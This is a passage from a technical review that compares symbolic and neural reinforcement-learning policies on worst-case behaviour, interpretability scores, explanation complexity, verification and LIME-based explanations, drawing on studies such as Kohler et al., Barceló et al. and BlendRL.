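They also searched for the worst 1,000-step episode of each policy. For one distilled formula in the training simulator, the return was −9,869.6, or −π² per step, which is exactly the penalty for hanging motionless, straight down. Every term in both distilled formulas contains sin θ or ω, which are both zero in that state, so the torque is zero and the pendulum stays where it is. Landajuela and colleagues' formula includes the constant 0.27, which gives the pendulum a push. Episodes that start at random almost never begin in exactly this state, so the fault doesn't show up in the mean return, but it is easy to find by substituting the numbers into the formula. The endless loops are much harder to spot by reading the formula, because they depend on how it interacts with the pendulum over many steps.

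Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more persistent bad behaviours. Their averages support this, and the small network falls between the formulas and the large network, but their worst cases fit the pattern less consistently. In a cart-pole task with a halved time step, the worst episode they found for the large network scored −396,075, compared with −11,204 for the formula. They studied only two small tasks and a few policies.

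By contrast, Hein and colleagues' formulas transferred better than their network from the world model to the real dynamics. The two findings are compatible. The network had apparently learned to exploit errors in the world model, which the short formulas were too simple to do. The comparison also used average penalties, which can hide rare disasters.

A readable policy is easier to inspect, but it still needs to be tested in the same way as a network, with unusual starting states, altered time steps, a search for the worst episode and, where possible, a proof. Small formulas make the proofs easier. For the large cart-pole network, Cyranka and colleagues couldn't rigorously compute the returns of the bad episodes because the error bounds grew too wide.

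### Explaining the copy or the original

If a distilled policy replaces the network, reading it shows exactly how the agent picks its actions. It then only has to perform well and safely, and no longer needs to match the network closely.

If the network stays in control, the copy is a global surrogate, and conclusions drawn from it hold for the network only where the two agree. Even a good copy can hide a fault in the network. When Zolman and colleagues trained their swing-up network for too long, it became unstable near the upright position. The polynomial they fitted to it was stable there and had a median return about 20% higher, so reading the polynomial would not have shown an engineer why the network was unstable.

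Two copies of one network can also lead to different explanations. Acero and Li's two kinds of boosted copy both matched the experts closely but ranked different features as most important. Many of the robot's features overlap, so a model can predict the same action from different ones. A copy's ranking therefore shows which features are enough to imitate the expert, but the expert may use different ones.

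It is not always clear whether a symbolic policy is a copy of another policy or an original. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains a network whose units behave like "and" and "or", then prunes it, rounds its weights and converts it into a logic program. No separate expert is involved, but the program is only a close approximation of the trained network. Cyranka and colleagues' formulas began as imitations of an expert, but tuning their constants for return turned them into new policies.

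Which policies to compare depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a symbolic form makes the same behaviour easier to explain, it is best to compare a network with a close symbolic copy and check that they agree in the states under test. If the question is whether a team should deploy a symbolic policy instead of a network, the comparison should use the best policy of each kind that can be produced within the budget, even if the two behave differently.

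## Scoring policies without human readers

Asking people which of two comparable policies is more explainable is slow and expensive, so researchers often compute a score from the policy itself. Reasonable scores can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, and researchers can improve most scores without making the policy any clearer.

### Counting parts

The simplest scores count the nodes of a tree, the weights of a network or the symbols in an equation. These counts work fairly well for comparing policies of the same class, since a tree with 10 questions is nearly always easier to read than one with 500. They are misleading for comparing different classes, because each decision follows a single path through a tree but uses every weight of a network.

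The following table shows the difference for four Mountain Car policies. The tree is full and has seven levels, the depth at which trees began to match Dahlin and colleagues' network. Its stored numbers are a feature and a threshold for each question, and an action at the end of each branch. The operations are additions, multiplications and comparisons.

| Policy | Numbers stored | Operations per decision |
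|---|---|---|
| Velocity rule, as a tree with one question | 4 | 1 |
| Linear policy with three scores | 9 | 14 |
| Full tree with seven levels | 382 | 7 |
| DQN | 1,419 | 2,762 |

The linear policy stores far fewer numbers than the seven-level tree but needs more operations, so which of them is simpler depends on the measure. The network stores less than four times as many numbers as this tree but needs almost 400 times as many operations. The count of stored numbers matters to someone who wants to understand the whole policy, while the count of operations matters to someone who wants to work out one action.

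For equations, someone also has to decide how much each kind of symbol counts. Hein and colleagues took their weights from Eureqa, a commercial program that searches for equations, and suggested that the experts who will receive a policy could set the weights themselves. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, estimated weights from people's answers instead. They collected 334 responses to an online survey with eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or graph, and half asked about its behaviour, such as whether it stays bounded as one variable changes. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted this score to the result:

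score = 79.1 − 0.2*ℓ* − 0.5*n*₁ − 3.4*n*₂ − 4.5*n*₃

where

- *ℓ* is the number of variables, constants and operations;
- *n*₁ is the number of operations;
- *n*₂ is the number of operations beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as sines;
- *n*₃ is the number of times one of these directly contains another.

Adding a constant to a formula lowers its score by 0.9 points, while putting a sine inside a cosine lowers it by 8.6. The policy "force = velocity" scores 78.9, and Landajuela and colleagues' pendulum formula scores about 60.

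This score explains only about half of the variation in the survey results. It also can't be applied to policies much longer than the survey's formulas. The score is meant to be a percentage, but the DQN in the table, written out as an equation, would score below −1,000. The score was useful as a target for genetic programming. On 13 regression problems, none of them a control task, it led to formulas at least as accurate as those found by minimising length, at the same point in the trade-off.

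### Timing 40,000 policies

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 study tries to put different classes of policy on one scale. It distilled neural experts into about 40,000 small policies for 16 tasks. Roughly 35,000 were for classic control tasks such as Mountain Car, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games, in which the policies received the coordinates of objects instead of pixels. There were four classes:

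- linear policies;
- ordinary decision trees, with 4 to 128 nodes;
- oblique trees of the same sizes, whose questions test a weighted sum of features;
- networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units.

Kohler and colleagues scored each policy on its time per decision and its size in bytes. These scores correspond to two senses of simulatability in Lipton's essay. The time stands for the effort of working out one action, and the size for the effort of reading the whole policy.

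Before timing the policies, Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" each one, rewriting it as plain Python code that performs one operation after another, like the three lines of arithmetic for the linear Mountain Car policy. They then ran the programs on identical processors for 100 episodes each. Timing the original policies would mostly have measured the software, because a library computes a network with fast array operations, and the call that runs it looks the same regardless of the network's size. Without unfolding, policies of the same class got nearly the same scores even when their numbers of parameters were very different.

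Trees beat networks on time, but networks could beat trees with a similar number of parameters on size. If size means the size of the program text, indentation may be part of the reason. The seven-level tree from the table would take about 13,000 bytes if written as nested if-statements with Python's standard four spaces per level, and two-thirds of those bytes would be spaces. The DQN has almost four times as many numbers but would take only roughly 18,000 bytes. Indenting the tree with tabs would halve its size without changing how easy it is to read.

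For each task, Kohler and colleagues then took the policy with the highest reward in each class and compared reward with simplicity:

| Task | State features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 8 | A network gave the best trade-off |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 17 | Some fairly simple policies solved it |
| Pong | 20 | A tree gave the best trade-off |
| Seaquest | 180 | No distilled policy solved it |

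On LunarLander and Pong, each game's winner was the same on both scores. This is good evidence that neither symbolic policies nor networks offer the better trade-off in general. On LunarLander, policies could also become simpler up to a point without losing reward.

Only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a policy generalise, because a simpler policy is less able to fit accidental details. Alternatively, sharp thresholds may happen to suit Pong, in which case the tree's form helped rather than its simplicity.

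The Seaquest result is weak evidence about symbolic policies in particular, because the distilled networks failed too. None of these networks had more than 16 units in a layer, and the study produced only about 100 policies per Atari game. Whether a task counts as solved also depends on a reward threshold, and Kohler and colleagues adjusted some thresholds by judgement.

They also trained a model to predict the simplicity scores from properties of the task. The number of state features mattered most, with 81% of the total importance for time and 36% for size. That fits the failure on Seaquest, but 16 tasks are very few for separating the effects of seven properties.

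The study found that trees are faster than networks. It doesn't cover nonlinear equations, rule lists or logic programs, so it doesn't show how trees or networks compare with a formula like the one for the pendulum.

### Machine time and human effort

Kohler and colleagues defend their scores partly because the scores agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than equations. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested the link between computation and human effort directly. They asked 1,000 people to work out the output of three small classifiers by hand, and then the output after a slight change to the input. They also counted the operations a computer needs for the same calculation. For a tree, a path with 5 questions took 17 operations and a path with 10 took 32.

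The table gives the share of correct answers among the 930 participants who passed a check and said they had really tried. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task | Tree | Weighted sum (logistic regression) | Network with 3 hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the output | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Work out the output after a small change | 77% | 62% | 54% |

People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Trees were the only policies for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The networks always needed more operations than the weighted sums, so the experiment can't show whether people did worse on networks because of the extra arithmetic or for some other reason. The number of operations therefore seems to predict response time fairly well and accuracy less well.

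Machine time also doesn't reflect several things that matter to people. A processor multiplies 30.830 by −0.0173 as quickly as 2 by 3. It computes a sine in one call, although sines carried some of the largest penalties in Virgolin and colleagues' formula. Renaming "velocity" to "feature 12" doesn't change the time. A person may also notice that two branches of a tree mirror each other and read only one, but the size in bytes includes both.

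Large differences in time are still informative, because nobody will work through 2,762 operations to check one push of a car. But a 20% difference between two short policies probably means nothing.

### How hard explanations are to compute

Another way to compare policies is by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their actions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define four such questions for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no.

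As an example, suppose a delivery robot drives on if

2 × parcel − obstacle − low battery ≥ 1,

where each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The robot has a parcel, a clear path and a charged battery, so it drives on. The four questions, or queries, are:

- *Minimum change required*: can changing at most *k* features flip the output? Here, taking away the parcel is enough, so the answer is yes even for *k* = 1.
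- *Minimum sufficient reason*: do *k* or fewer features guarantee the output, whatever the others are? The parcel and the clear path do, but no single feature does, so the answer is yes for *k* = 2 and no for *k* = 1.
- *Check sufficient reason*: does a given set of features guarantee the output? The parcel alone doesn't, because the robot stops if there is an obstacle and the battery is low.
- *Count completions*: with some features fixed, how many combinations of the others give a yes? With a parcel, the robot drives on in three of the four combinations.

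The first two queries correspond to the minimal counterfactuals and proved reasons described earlier. Barceló and colleagues work out how hard each query is to answer for three classes of model. A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can merge and which never tests a feature twice on the same path. A perceptron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, as the robot does. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network.

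| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the time needed to answer a query grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes the query practical. For NP-complete and coNP-complete queries, no known method is fast in every case. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete queries are harder, and #P-complete counting problems the hardest of these.

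For some policies, a simple algorithm can find the fewest feature changes that switch the output. For a perceptron, the algorithm ranks the features by how strongly each supports the current output, then flips them in that order until the output changes. For a decision diagram, it works up from the leaves and records the fewest changes needed to reach the other output.

Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another for a given query if answering that query falls in a lower complexity class for the first type. If these complexity classes really differ, decision diagrams are more interpretable than networks on all four queries. Perceptrons are more interpretable than networks on three and tie on counting. However, a fast method can approximate the count for a perceptron but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. Neither diagrams nor perceptrons are more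 interpretable overall. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for an ordinary decision tree, which people often treat as the standard example of an interpretable policy.

Depth can also affect how hard a network is to explain. For *minimum change required*, Barceló and colleagues show that a restricted type of network is easier to explain with 6 layers than with 36. Policy networks in control often have two or three layers, so this result doesn't help to choose between them.

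### What the complexity results mean for control

These results describe the worst case in a class, so they can't rank two particular policies. The velocity rule is still easy to explain when written as a tiny network. A tree with a million branches belongs to the "interpretable" class because a computer can query it quickly, even though nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, and they acknowledge that the ranking depends on the choice of queries.

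The inputs are another limitation, since position and velocity are not yes-or-no features. For trees this makes little difference to *minimum change required*. Each branch of an ordinary tree covers a box of states, with a range for every feature, so a program can find the nearest state with a different action by checking the boxes one at a time. More generally, *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) reports that for trees and networks the complexity of such queries is the same for discrete and continuous inputs.

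The complexity of querying equations is less settled. Barceló and colleagues' perceptrons cover only a weighted sum with a threshold. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz extend the analysis to additive models, which add up one curve for each feature. With continuous inputs and smooth curves made of cubic pieces, the first three queries take polynomial time and counting is #P-complete. If each curve is itself a neural network or a set of boosted trees, *minimum change required* becomes NP-complete and the two queries about sufficient reasons become coNP-hard. This harder group includes explainable boosting machines, the form of one of Acero and Li's walking policies, so these models can be hard to query even if they look readable when plotted.

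Smooth additive models are easy because a program can find the highest and lowest value of each curve separately and add them up. That doesn't work for the pendulum formula, which divides the angular velocity by the cosine of the angle. Neither paper covers such equations, so the papers don't show that equations in general are easier to explain than networks.

Many control tasks also have so few features that some of the computational hardness doesn't matter. Mountain Car has two features, so only four sets of features could be a sufficient reason. Checking each set can still be slow for a network with many units.

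All of these queries concern single inputs except one in Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz's paper, which is whether a feature is redundant for every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) develops the same approach for questions about a model's overall logic, again for trees, linear models and networks.

### Verification time

A related score is the time a solver takes to prove a property of a policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* introduced VIPER to make such proofs feasible. According to Kohler and colleagues, that paper also compared verification times for trees and networks. They object that the two kinds of policy require different solvers, so the comparison partly reflects differences between the solvers.

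In Kohler and colleagues' own test, each query specifies a range of states and a range of actions, and a solver checks whether the policy ever takes such an action in such a state. For LunarLander, a query might test whether the craft ever pushes downwards when it is close to the ground. If the solver proves that it never does, the craft is safe in that respect. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries for each robot task and timed those that ended in a proof of this kind. They did this only for networks, to avoid comparing different solvers.

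Verification took less time for networks that scored better on time per decision and size, and the relationship was roughly exponential. Kohler and colleagues see this as support for their scores and for a claim they attribute to Barceló and colleagues, that verification time grows exponentially with the number of parameters. But Barceló and colleagues prove that the queries are complete for certain complexity classes, which doesn't establish exponential growth.

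The result shows that smaller networks are quicker to verify, but it isn't evidence that trees are, and it doesn't link any of the scores to human understanding. Random queries may also be much easier than the ones a safety engineer would ask. Kohler and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to design queries that cover all the risks.

### Language models as test readers

Large language models can read a program and describe it in words, which makes them a cheap substitute for human readers. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, built a score called LINT on this idea:

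1. One model, the explainer, receives the program and describes it in plain language. Its instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line descriptions.
2. Another, the verifier, checks the description for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer tries again.
3. A third, the reconstructor, sees only the description and the rules of the programming language, and writes a new program.
4. The new program and the original act in the same situations, and the score is how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1.

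The reconstructor makes five attempts, and the best one counts. Without step 2, the explainer could list every weight of a neural network, and the reconstructor would copy the network perfectly without anyone having understood it.

To test the score, Bashir and colleagues took programs and made them harder to read without changing what they do. They used GPT-4 for all three roles. On ten short programming problems, LINT gave every normal program 1.0 and every obfuscated version, taken from the winners of a contest for unreadable code, 0.0. They also scored policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game, to which they added useless lines:

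| Policies and measure | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 synthesised by computer: same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 20 synthesised by computer: same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |
| 10 written by people: same action | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 10 written by people: same match result | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The scores fall as expected, but they should be compared with a baseline. Another program picked at random from the synthesised set chose the same action as the original 73.3% of the time, so a score of 0.732 means that the description carried almost no useful information about that particular policy.

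The test is also easier than it looks. Adding useless lines makes a program longer, so counting lines would have ranked the three MicroRTS versions correctly too. Bashir and colleagues did not compare programs of equal length or compare a program against a small network, either of which would have been a harder test.

"Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models" warns that a language model may know more about strategy games than the people who will read the policy, or less about an unusual programming language. It also advises against using LINT as a training objective, because the system could learn to get around the rules for descriptions. Scores from different language models shouldn't be compared either, since a stronger model could probably rebuild programs that GPT-4 couldn't, even though those programs would be no easier for people to understand.

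Another approach is to give a language model an explanation and ask it to predict what the explained system will do. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found two problems with this kind of test. They worked with text classifiers and chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, which means a language model that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50% of the time. Yet on several data sets, language models given only the task and the class names matched the classifier more than 70% of the time. Adding explanations, including some from LIME, changed their predictions only slightly.

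Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The explanation that scored best then just named the class, which revealed what each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on many of the classifier's errors.

The same problem could easily arise with policies. A language model has probably learned that the car in Mountain Car has to build up speed, so it could predict the actions of a sensible policy without reading the policy or its explanation. A better test would include policies that behave oddly, such as the linear policy with its scores for left and right swapped. Bashir and colleagues ran a similar control for LINT. They asked GPT-4 to write a program that plays well, without any description, and the program's match results agreed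 with the original's only 42% of the time.

### Metrics that guide a search

If a score captures something useful about a policy, it might also help to find better policies. *Can Explainability Metrics Improve Genetic Programming?* (Paul, Plump and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the game 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four board and merges equal ones. The study starts from a program that won a competition for interpretable control policies. The program evolves ordered lists of conditions, each paired with a direction to move in.

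The first step was to look for properties that go with good play. Policies with similar structure, measured by how many edits turn one into the other, didn't perform similarly, which makes sense because changing one condition can ruin a policy. Whether two policies chose the same moves on the same boards was hardly a better guide to whether they performed similarly. How evenly a policy used the four directions and its *first action agreement* together accounted for over 80% of the variation in performance. First action agreement measures how often the conditions behind a move mention that move's direction first. For example, "move right if moving right gains more than moving left" agrees, but "move right if it is possible to move down" doesn't.

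Paul and colleagues then added a mutation that rewrites a condition so that its first direction matches the move. The average highest tile reached by the best policy was 1,021 over 50 runs with the mutation and 927 over 50 runs without it, a statistically significant gain of about 10%.

This improves the search, but it isn't evidence that the policies became easier to understand. Paul and colleagues compared their metrics with performance but never with human readers. A condition that includes the direction of the move does seem more natural to read, so the metric may also track readability, but that is a guess. The metric applies only to policies with explicit conditions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) likewise introduces metrics for symbolic representations extracted from policies. Such metrics can compare two sets of rules, but they can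 score a network only through rules extracted from it.

### Choosing a score

A fair comparison should report at least one score for a single decision and one for the whole policy, because trees can score better than networks on one and worse on the other. Choosing the scores before seeing the results also helps. The table lists what each score measures, which policies it tends to favour and how someone could improve the score without making the policy clearer.

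| Criterion | What it measures | What it favours | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes or parameters | How much the policy stores | Linear policies and short equations | Put a complicated formula in each node |
| Weighted symbol count | Length and difficulty of an equation | Short equations without nested functions | Choose convenient weights, or hide a calculation inside a new state feature |
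| Operations or time per decision | Effort to work out one action | Trees, even enormous ones | Replace the policy with a huge lookup table |
| Size in bytes | Effort to read the whole policy | Linear policies, and some networks over trees | Shorten names, round numbers or change the indentation |
| Complexity of explanation queries | Worst-case difficulty for a computer, for a whole class | Trees and perceptrons | Rewrite a network as a gigantic tree |
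| Verification time | Time to prove that certain actions never occur | Small networks; Kohler and colleagues didn't time trees | Ask easy queries, or use a policy that rarely changes its action |
| Rebuilding by a language model | Whether a description in words preserves the behaviour | Programs in familiar languages | Smuggle code into the description, or switch to a stronger model |
| Prediction by a language model | Whether an explanation helps to predict outputs | Systems that behave as the model would expect | Test only ordinary cases, or put the answer in the explanation |
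| First action agreement | Whether conditions mention the move they lead to | Policies with explicit conditions; it can't score networks | Add harmless conditions that name the right direction |

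## Running the same local explainer on both kinds of policy

A more direct comparison would explain the actions of a symbolic and a neural policy with the same tool, such as LIME, and compare the explanations' scores. But LIME uses only a policy's outputs, so the scores can't show that one policy is easier to read than the other. Suppose someone rewrote the Mountain Car rule "push right if the velocity is above zero" as a network with a million weights that gave the same output in every state. Given the same perturbed copies of a state, LIME would return the same coefficients for both. Any difference between two policies' LIME scores must therefore come from their outputs or from the setup of the experiment.

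### What to hold fixed and what to compare

The two policies should match on inputs, return and the other conditions for a fair comparison. LIME should then explain the same type of output for both, in the same states, with the same perturbed copies of each state and the same settings. It's best to use states that both policies visit and in which they choose the same action. Otherwise, one policy may score better only because the states it usually visits are further from those where its action changes, or the two explanations may explain different actions.

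Four measures are worth comparing:

| Measure | What a difference may show about the policies | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit (R²) on fresh copies | One policy's output is closer to a straight line near these states | The type of output, the width of the neighbourhood or the form of the surrogate |
| Stability between nearby states | One policy changes its behaviour more abruptly | Too few copies |
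| Number of features needed | One policy responds to fewer features | Features that duplicate each other, or a target for the fit that one policy can't reach |
| Agreement with known structure | Nothing by itself, because only the symbolic policy has a structure to check | An explainer that works badly on this type of policy |

One can count the features needed by refitting the surrogate with one feature, then two, and so on, until R² reaches, say, 90% of its value with all the features. For the velocity rule, R² would not reach a fixed target such as 0.9.

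Checking explanations against a symbolic policy's known structure tests the explainer, and training a network to imitate that policy extends the test to networks. Once the two policies agree almost everywhere, the same explainer can be run on both. If LIME attributes the action to velocity for the symbolic policy but to position for the network, either the network depends on position in states that training rarely covered, or the explainer has failed. Changing only the position and querying the network again would show which.

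### How a one-line rule can score worse than a network

The velocity rule's low R² values follow from its LIME slope, φ(*z*)/*h*. Here *h* is the standard deviation of the copies' velocities, *z* is the car's distance from the threshold in standard deviations, and φ is the standard normal density. Let *P* be the normal cumulative probability at *z*, which is the share of copies with the same action as the car. The variance of the velocities is *h*², so the line explains a variance of (φ(*z*)/*h*)² × *h*² = φ(*z*)². The total variance of a yes-or-no label is *P*(1 − *P*), which gives

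R² = φ(*z*)² / [*P*(1 − *P*)].

A comparison policy pushes right with a probability that rises gradually with velocity, following a normal cumulative curve with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Its more probable action matches the rule's in every state. The table gives R² for the rule's label and for this policy's probability, with many copies and no penalty.

| Distance to the threshold | Velocity rule | Gradual policy, *s* = *h* | Gradual policy, *s* = 2*h* |
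|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

A network with thousands of weights could easily compute the gradual curve. It would then score 0.92, while a rule that anyone can read scores 0.13. The network's coefficient would also vary less between runs. At a distance of one standard deviation, with 5,000 copies, the rule's coefficient varies by about 2% and the more gradual policy's by about 0.5%.

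The gap in R² widens in narrow neighbourhoods. Dahlin and colleagues' DQN sets negative results to zero at each layer, so its Q-values are exactly linear within small regions of the state space. As the neighbourhood's width shrinks, R² for such a network approaches 1 in almost any state, while R² for the rule approaches zero. A perfect fit then results from how the network is built and doesn't indicate whether a person could follow the network.

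The network's advantage would disappear if LIME explained the network's more probable action instead of the probability it outputs, because the network would then get the same R² as the rule. The advantage would reverse if the surrogate were a tree with one question, which would fit the rule perfectly but explain at most 64% of the variance of an output that is linear in velocity. (The limit is the same as before because the squared correlation between two quantities doesn't depend on which one predicts the other.) A linear surrogate therefore fits smooth policies better and a tree fits policies with thresholds better, whether or not the policies are symbolic.

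### Logic and neural agents explained side by side

Nobody seems to have published a controlled LIME comparison of matched symbolic and neural policies. Studies that apply LIME to policies usually cover only neural networks. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* cites one such study, on a ship-docking policy. The nearest evidence comes from other explainers.

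*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) explains a logic agent and a neural agent in the same state of a small game, where the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. Both agents receive descriptions of the objects instead of pixels. The logic agent, NUDGE, uses weighted rules such as "go right if you don't have the key and the key is to your right". The explainer for both agents is the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each input affects the action.

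For the logic agent, which went right, the facts with large gradients included "the agent does not have the key" and "the key is on the right". For the neural agent, the highest scores were:

- the key's horizontal position (1.22);
- the key's horizontal velocity (1.21);
- the enemy's vertical velocity (1.10);
- the door's horizontal position (0.77).

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that NUDGE gives better explanations, because the key's velocity is irrelevant and the player's own position should have ranked high. But the scores may describe the network accurately. If the key never moves in the game, the network was never trained on a moving key, and the gradient measures how it responds to an impossible state. The logic agent's inputs also give it an advantage. "The key is on the right" already compares two positions, while the network has to make that comparison from coordinates. A network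 that received the same facts might have produced an equally tidy explanation. The example also covers only one state, so it can't show how often the neural explanation goes wrong.

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, put both kinds of policy inside one agent. A neural part works from pixels and a logic part from named objects, and a weight β between 0 and 1 combines them:

action probability = β × neural probability + (1 − β) × logic probability.

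In the version with readable blending, rules set the blending weight β. In Kangaroo, an Atari game where the player climbs ladders to rescue a joey, the neural part dominates when a monkey or falling coconut is near, and the logic part dominates when nothing is around. Shindo and colleagues explained the logic part with gradients on its facts and the neural part with integrated gradients, a related method that adds up gradients between a reference image and the real one.

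The case study covers a few states from Kangaroo and the submarine game Seaquest. When the logic part was in control, its explanations clearly identified the relevant objects, while the neural maps were very noisy and highlighted nothing useful. When the neural part was in control, the logic explanations were still clear but could omit a decisive object, such as a monkey close to the player, while the neural maps were still noisy but highlighted relevant objects.

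The logic explanations leave out the monkeys in Kangaroo, but they are faithful to the logic part of the agent. Its rules mention only the player and the ladders, because Shindo and colleagues deliberately left the punching of monkeys out of the prompt from which a language model wrote the rules. The neural maps may be noisy in calm states because the neural part has little influence there, so training does little to teach it what matters. Explanations based on pixels are also noisier than those based on named objects, whatever the policy, and the two parts had different explainers.

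The monkey can also affect the action without appearing in either part's explanation. Suppose the logic part gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and the neural part gives it 0.1. If the monkey's approach raises β from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of going right falls from 0.74 to 0.26, even if neither part's output changes. A full gradient includes this effect through β, but merging the two maps in proportion to β leaves it out. Explaining such an agent therefore also requires explaining which part is in control and why.

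### One surrogate for a logic program and three networks

Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, fitted the same kind of surrogate to both kinds of policy, although the surrogate was global. Their agents explored Wumpus World, a small grid with a piece of gold, several pits and a monster. An agent feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to the monster. One agent was a logic program and the other three were DQNs. For each agent, Pawlicki and colleagues recorded its decisions and trained a decision tree to predict them.

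| | Logic program | Basic DQN | Explorative DQN | DQN with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 50.8% | 31.5% | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Rules in the surrogate tree | 9 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| Average conditions per rule | 3.89 | 3.92 | 3.67 | 4.31 |

Each tree predicted about 70% of its agent's decisions. Fidelity therefore did not distinguish the networks from the program, even though the program follows an explicit chain of 12 if-then steps that anyone can read. The tree probably fit the program poorly because it received only the agent's current observations, while the program also uses a record of the cells it has visited and the dangers it has located by deduction.

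The number of rules isn't a stable property of the policy, so the lower count is only weak evidence in favour of the logic program. In a separate comparison on a grid of the same size, the tree had 7 rules for the logic program and 15 for the DQN with memory. On the two largest grids, the tree for the logic program had 13 rules, although the program's decision procedure presumably stayed the same. The agents also differed in how well they played, so the difference in rule counts may not be due only to the type of policy.

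### Evolved formulas against LIME and SHAP

*Symbolic vs Black-Box Explanations* (Sepioło and Ligęza, 2025) compared LIME and SHAP with evolved formulas on two supervised tasks. The first was to predict the number of real solutions of a quadratic equation from its coefficients *a*, *b* and *c*, which depends on the sign of *d* = *b*² − 4*ac*. The evolutionary search found this formula and classified every example correctly. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, misclassified 4–5% of cases near *d* = 0. In explaining the forest, LIME mostly gave the largest weight to *b* and SHAP often gave it to *c*, but neither revealed the formula.

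In Sepioło and Ligęza's second task, classifying iris flowers, a rule based on petal length times petal width classified about 95% of the flowers correctly. They rate the formulas high on fidelity, simplicity, meaning and stability, and LIME and SHAP low or medium on each.

However, they ran LIME and SHAP only on the forest. They therefore compared reading the formulas with explaining the forest, which is a reasonable choice for a team to face but doesn't show how the explainers behave on symbolic models. The search for the final classification rule could also use the variable *d*, which the forest didn't have.

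Even applying LIME to the formula itself would not have revealed it. Near a given equation, the slopes of *d* are −4*c* for *a*, 2*b* for *b* and −4*a* for *c*. With *a* = 1, *b* = 5 and *c* = 2, these are −8, 10 and −4, so *b* ranks first. With *a* = 5, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, they are −4, 4 and −20, so *c* ranks first. The correct formula therefore produces explanations in which the most important coefficient changes from one equation to another. LIME and SHAP may also disagree simply because they measure different things.

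*Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (2023) is a rarer case of LIME applied to several types of model. It predicts remaining useful life with a neural network, an explainable boosting machine and two tree-based models. LIME identified the number of cycles as the main factor in all four. The paper describes the network and the boosting machine as having better "expressibility" than the tree models. That assessment may partly reflect LIME's linear surrogate, which suits gradual outputs better than outputs that change in steps.

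### Equations that a language model explains

In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) start from the opposite worry, that symbolic policies are too hard for most people to read. Their system, INSIGHT, learns equations that map the coordinates of objects in recent frames of Atari games to actions. A neural policy explores the game while the equations are trained to imitate that policy.

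GPT-4 explains an action using a description of the game, the coordinates, the action and the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to each coordinate. It interprets the whole policy by working through the equations in stages. When Luo and colleagues simply gave it the equations, it produced little more than a statement that the policy was complex.

For one action in Pong, the explanation showed that the decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball. Luo and colleagues suggest that the agent was exploiting the opponent's fixed way of playing. Findings like this make local explanations worthwhile, and a researcher could test this one by moving the opponent's paddle while leaving the ball in place.

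The explanations also contained errors. One was wrong about how the agent's own paddle moved, possibly because the estimated coordinates fluctuated. Another explanation was that moving upwards made the action "up" less likely, which followed from one part of the equations but was hard to establish for the rest. Luo and colleagues did not measure how accurate the explanations were and left that to future work.

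Fluent text can also add reasons that aren't in the policy. Shindo and colleagues used the same idea for BlendRL, and the generated explanation for one Kangaroo state is that the ladder is crucial for reaching the floors where the joey might be. The rule behind the action is only to go right if a ladder on the same floor is to the right. The mention of the joey comes from the game description in the prompt. A reader may find the longer version more helpful, but it explains why the action makes sense in the game and shouldn't count as evidence of what the policy represents.

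### Whether a readable policy needs a local explainer

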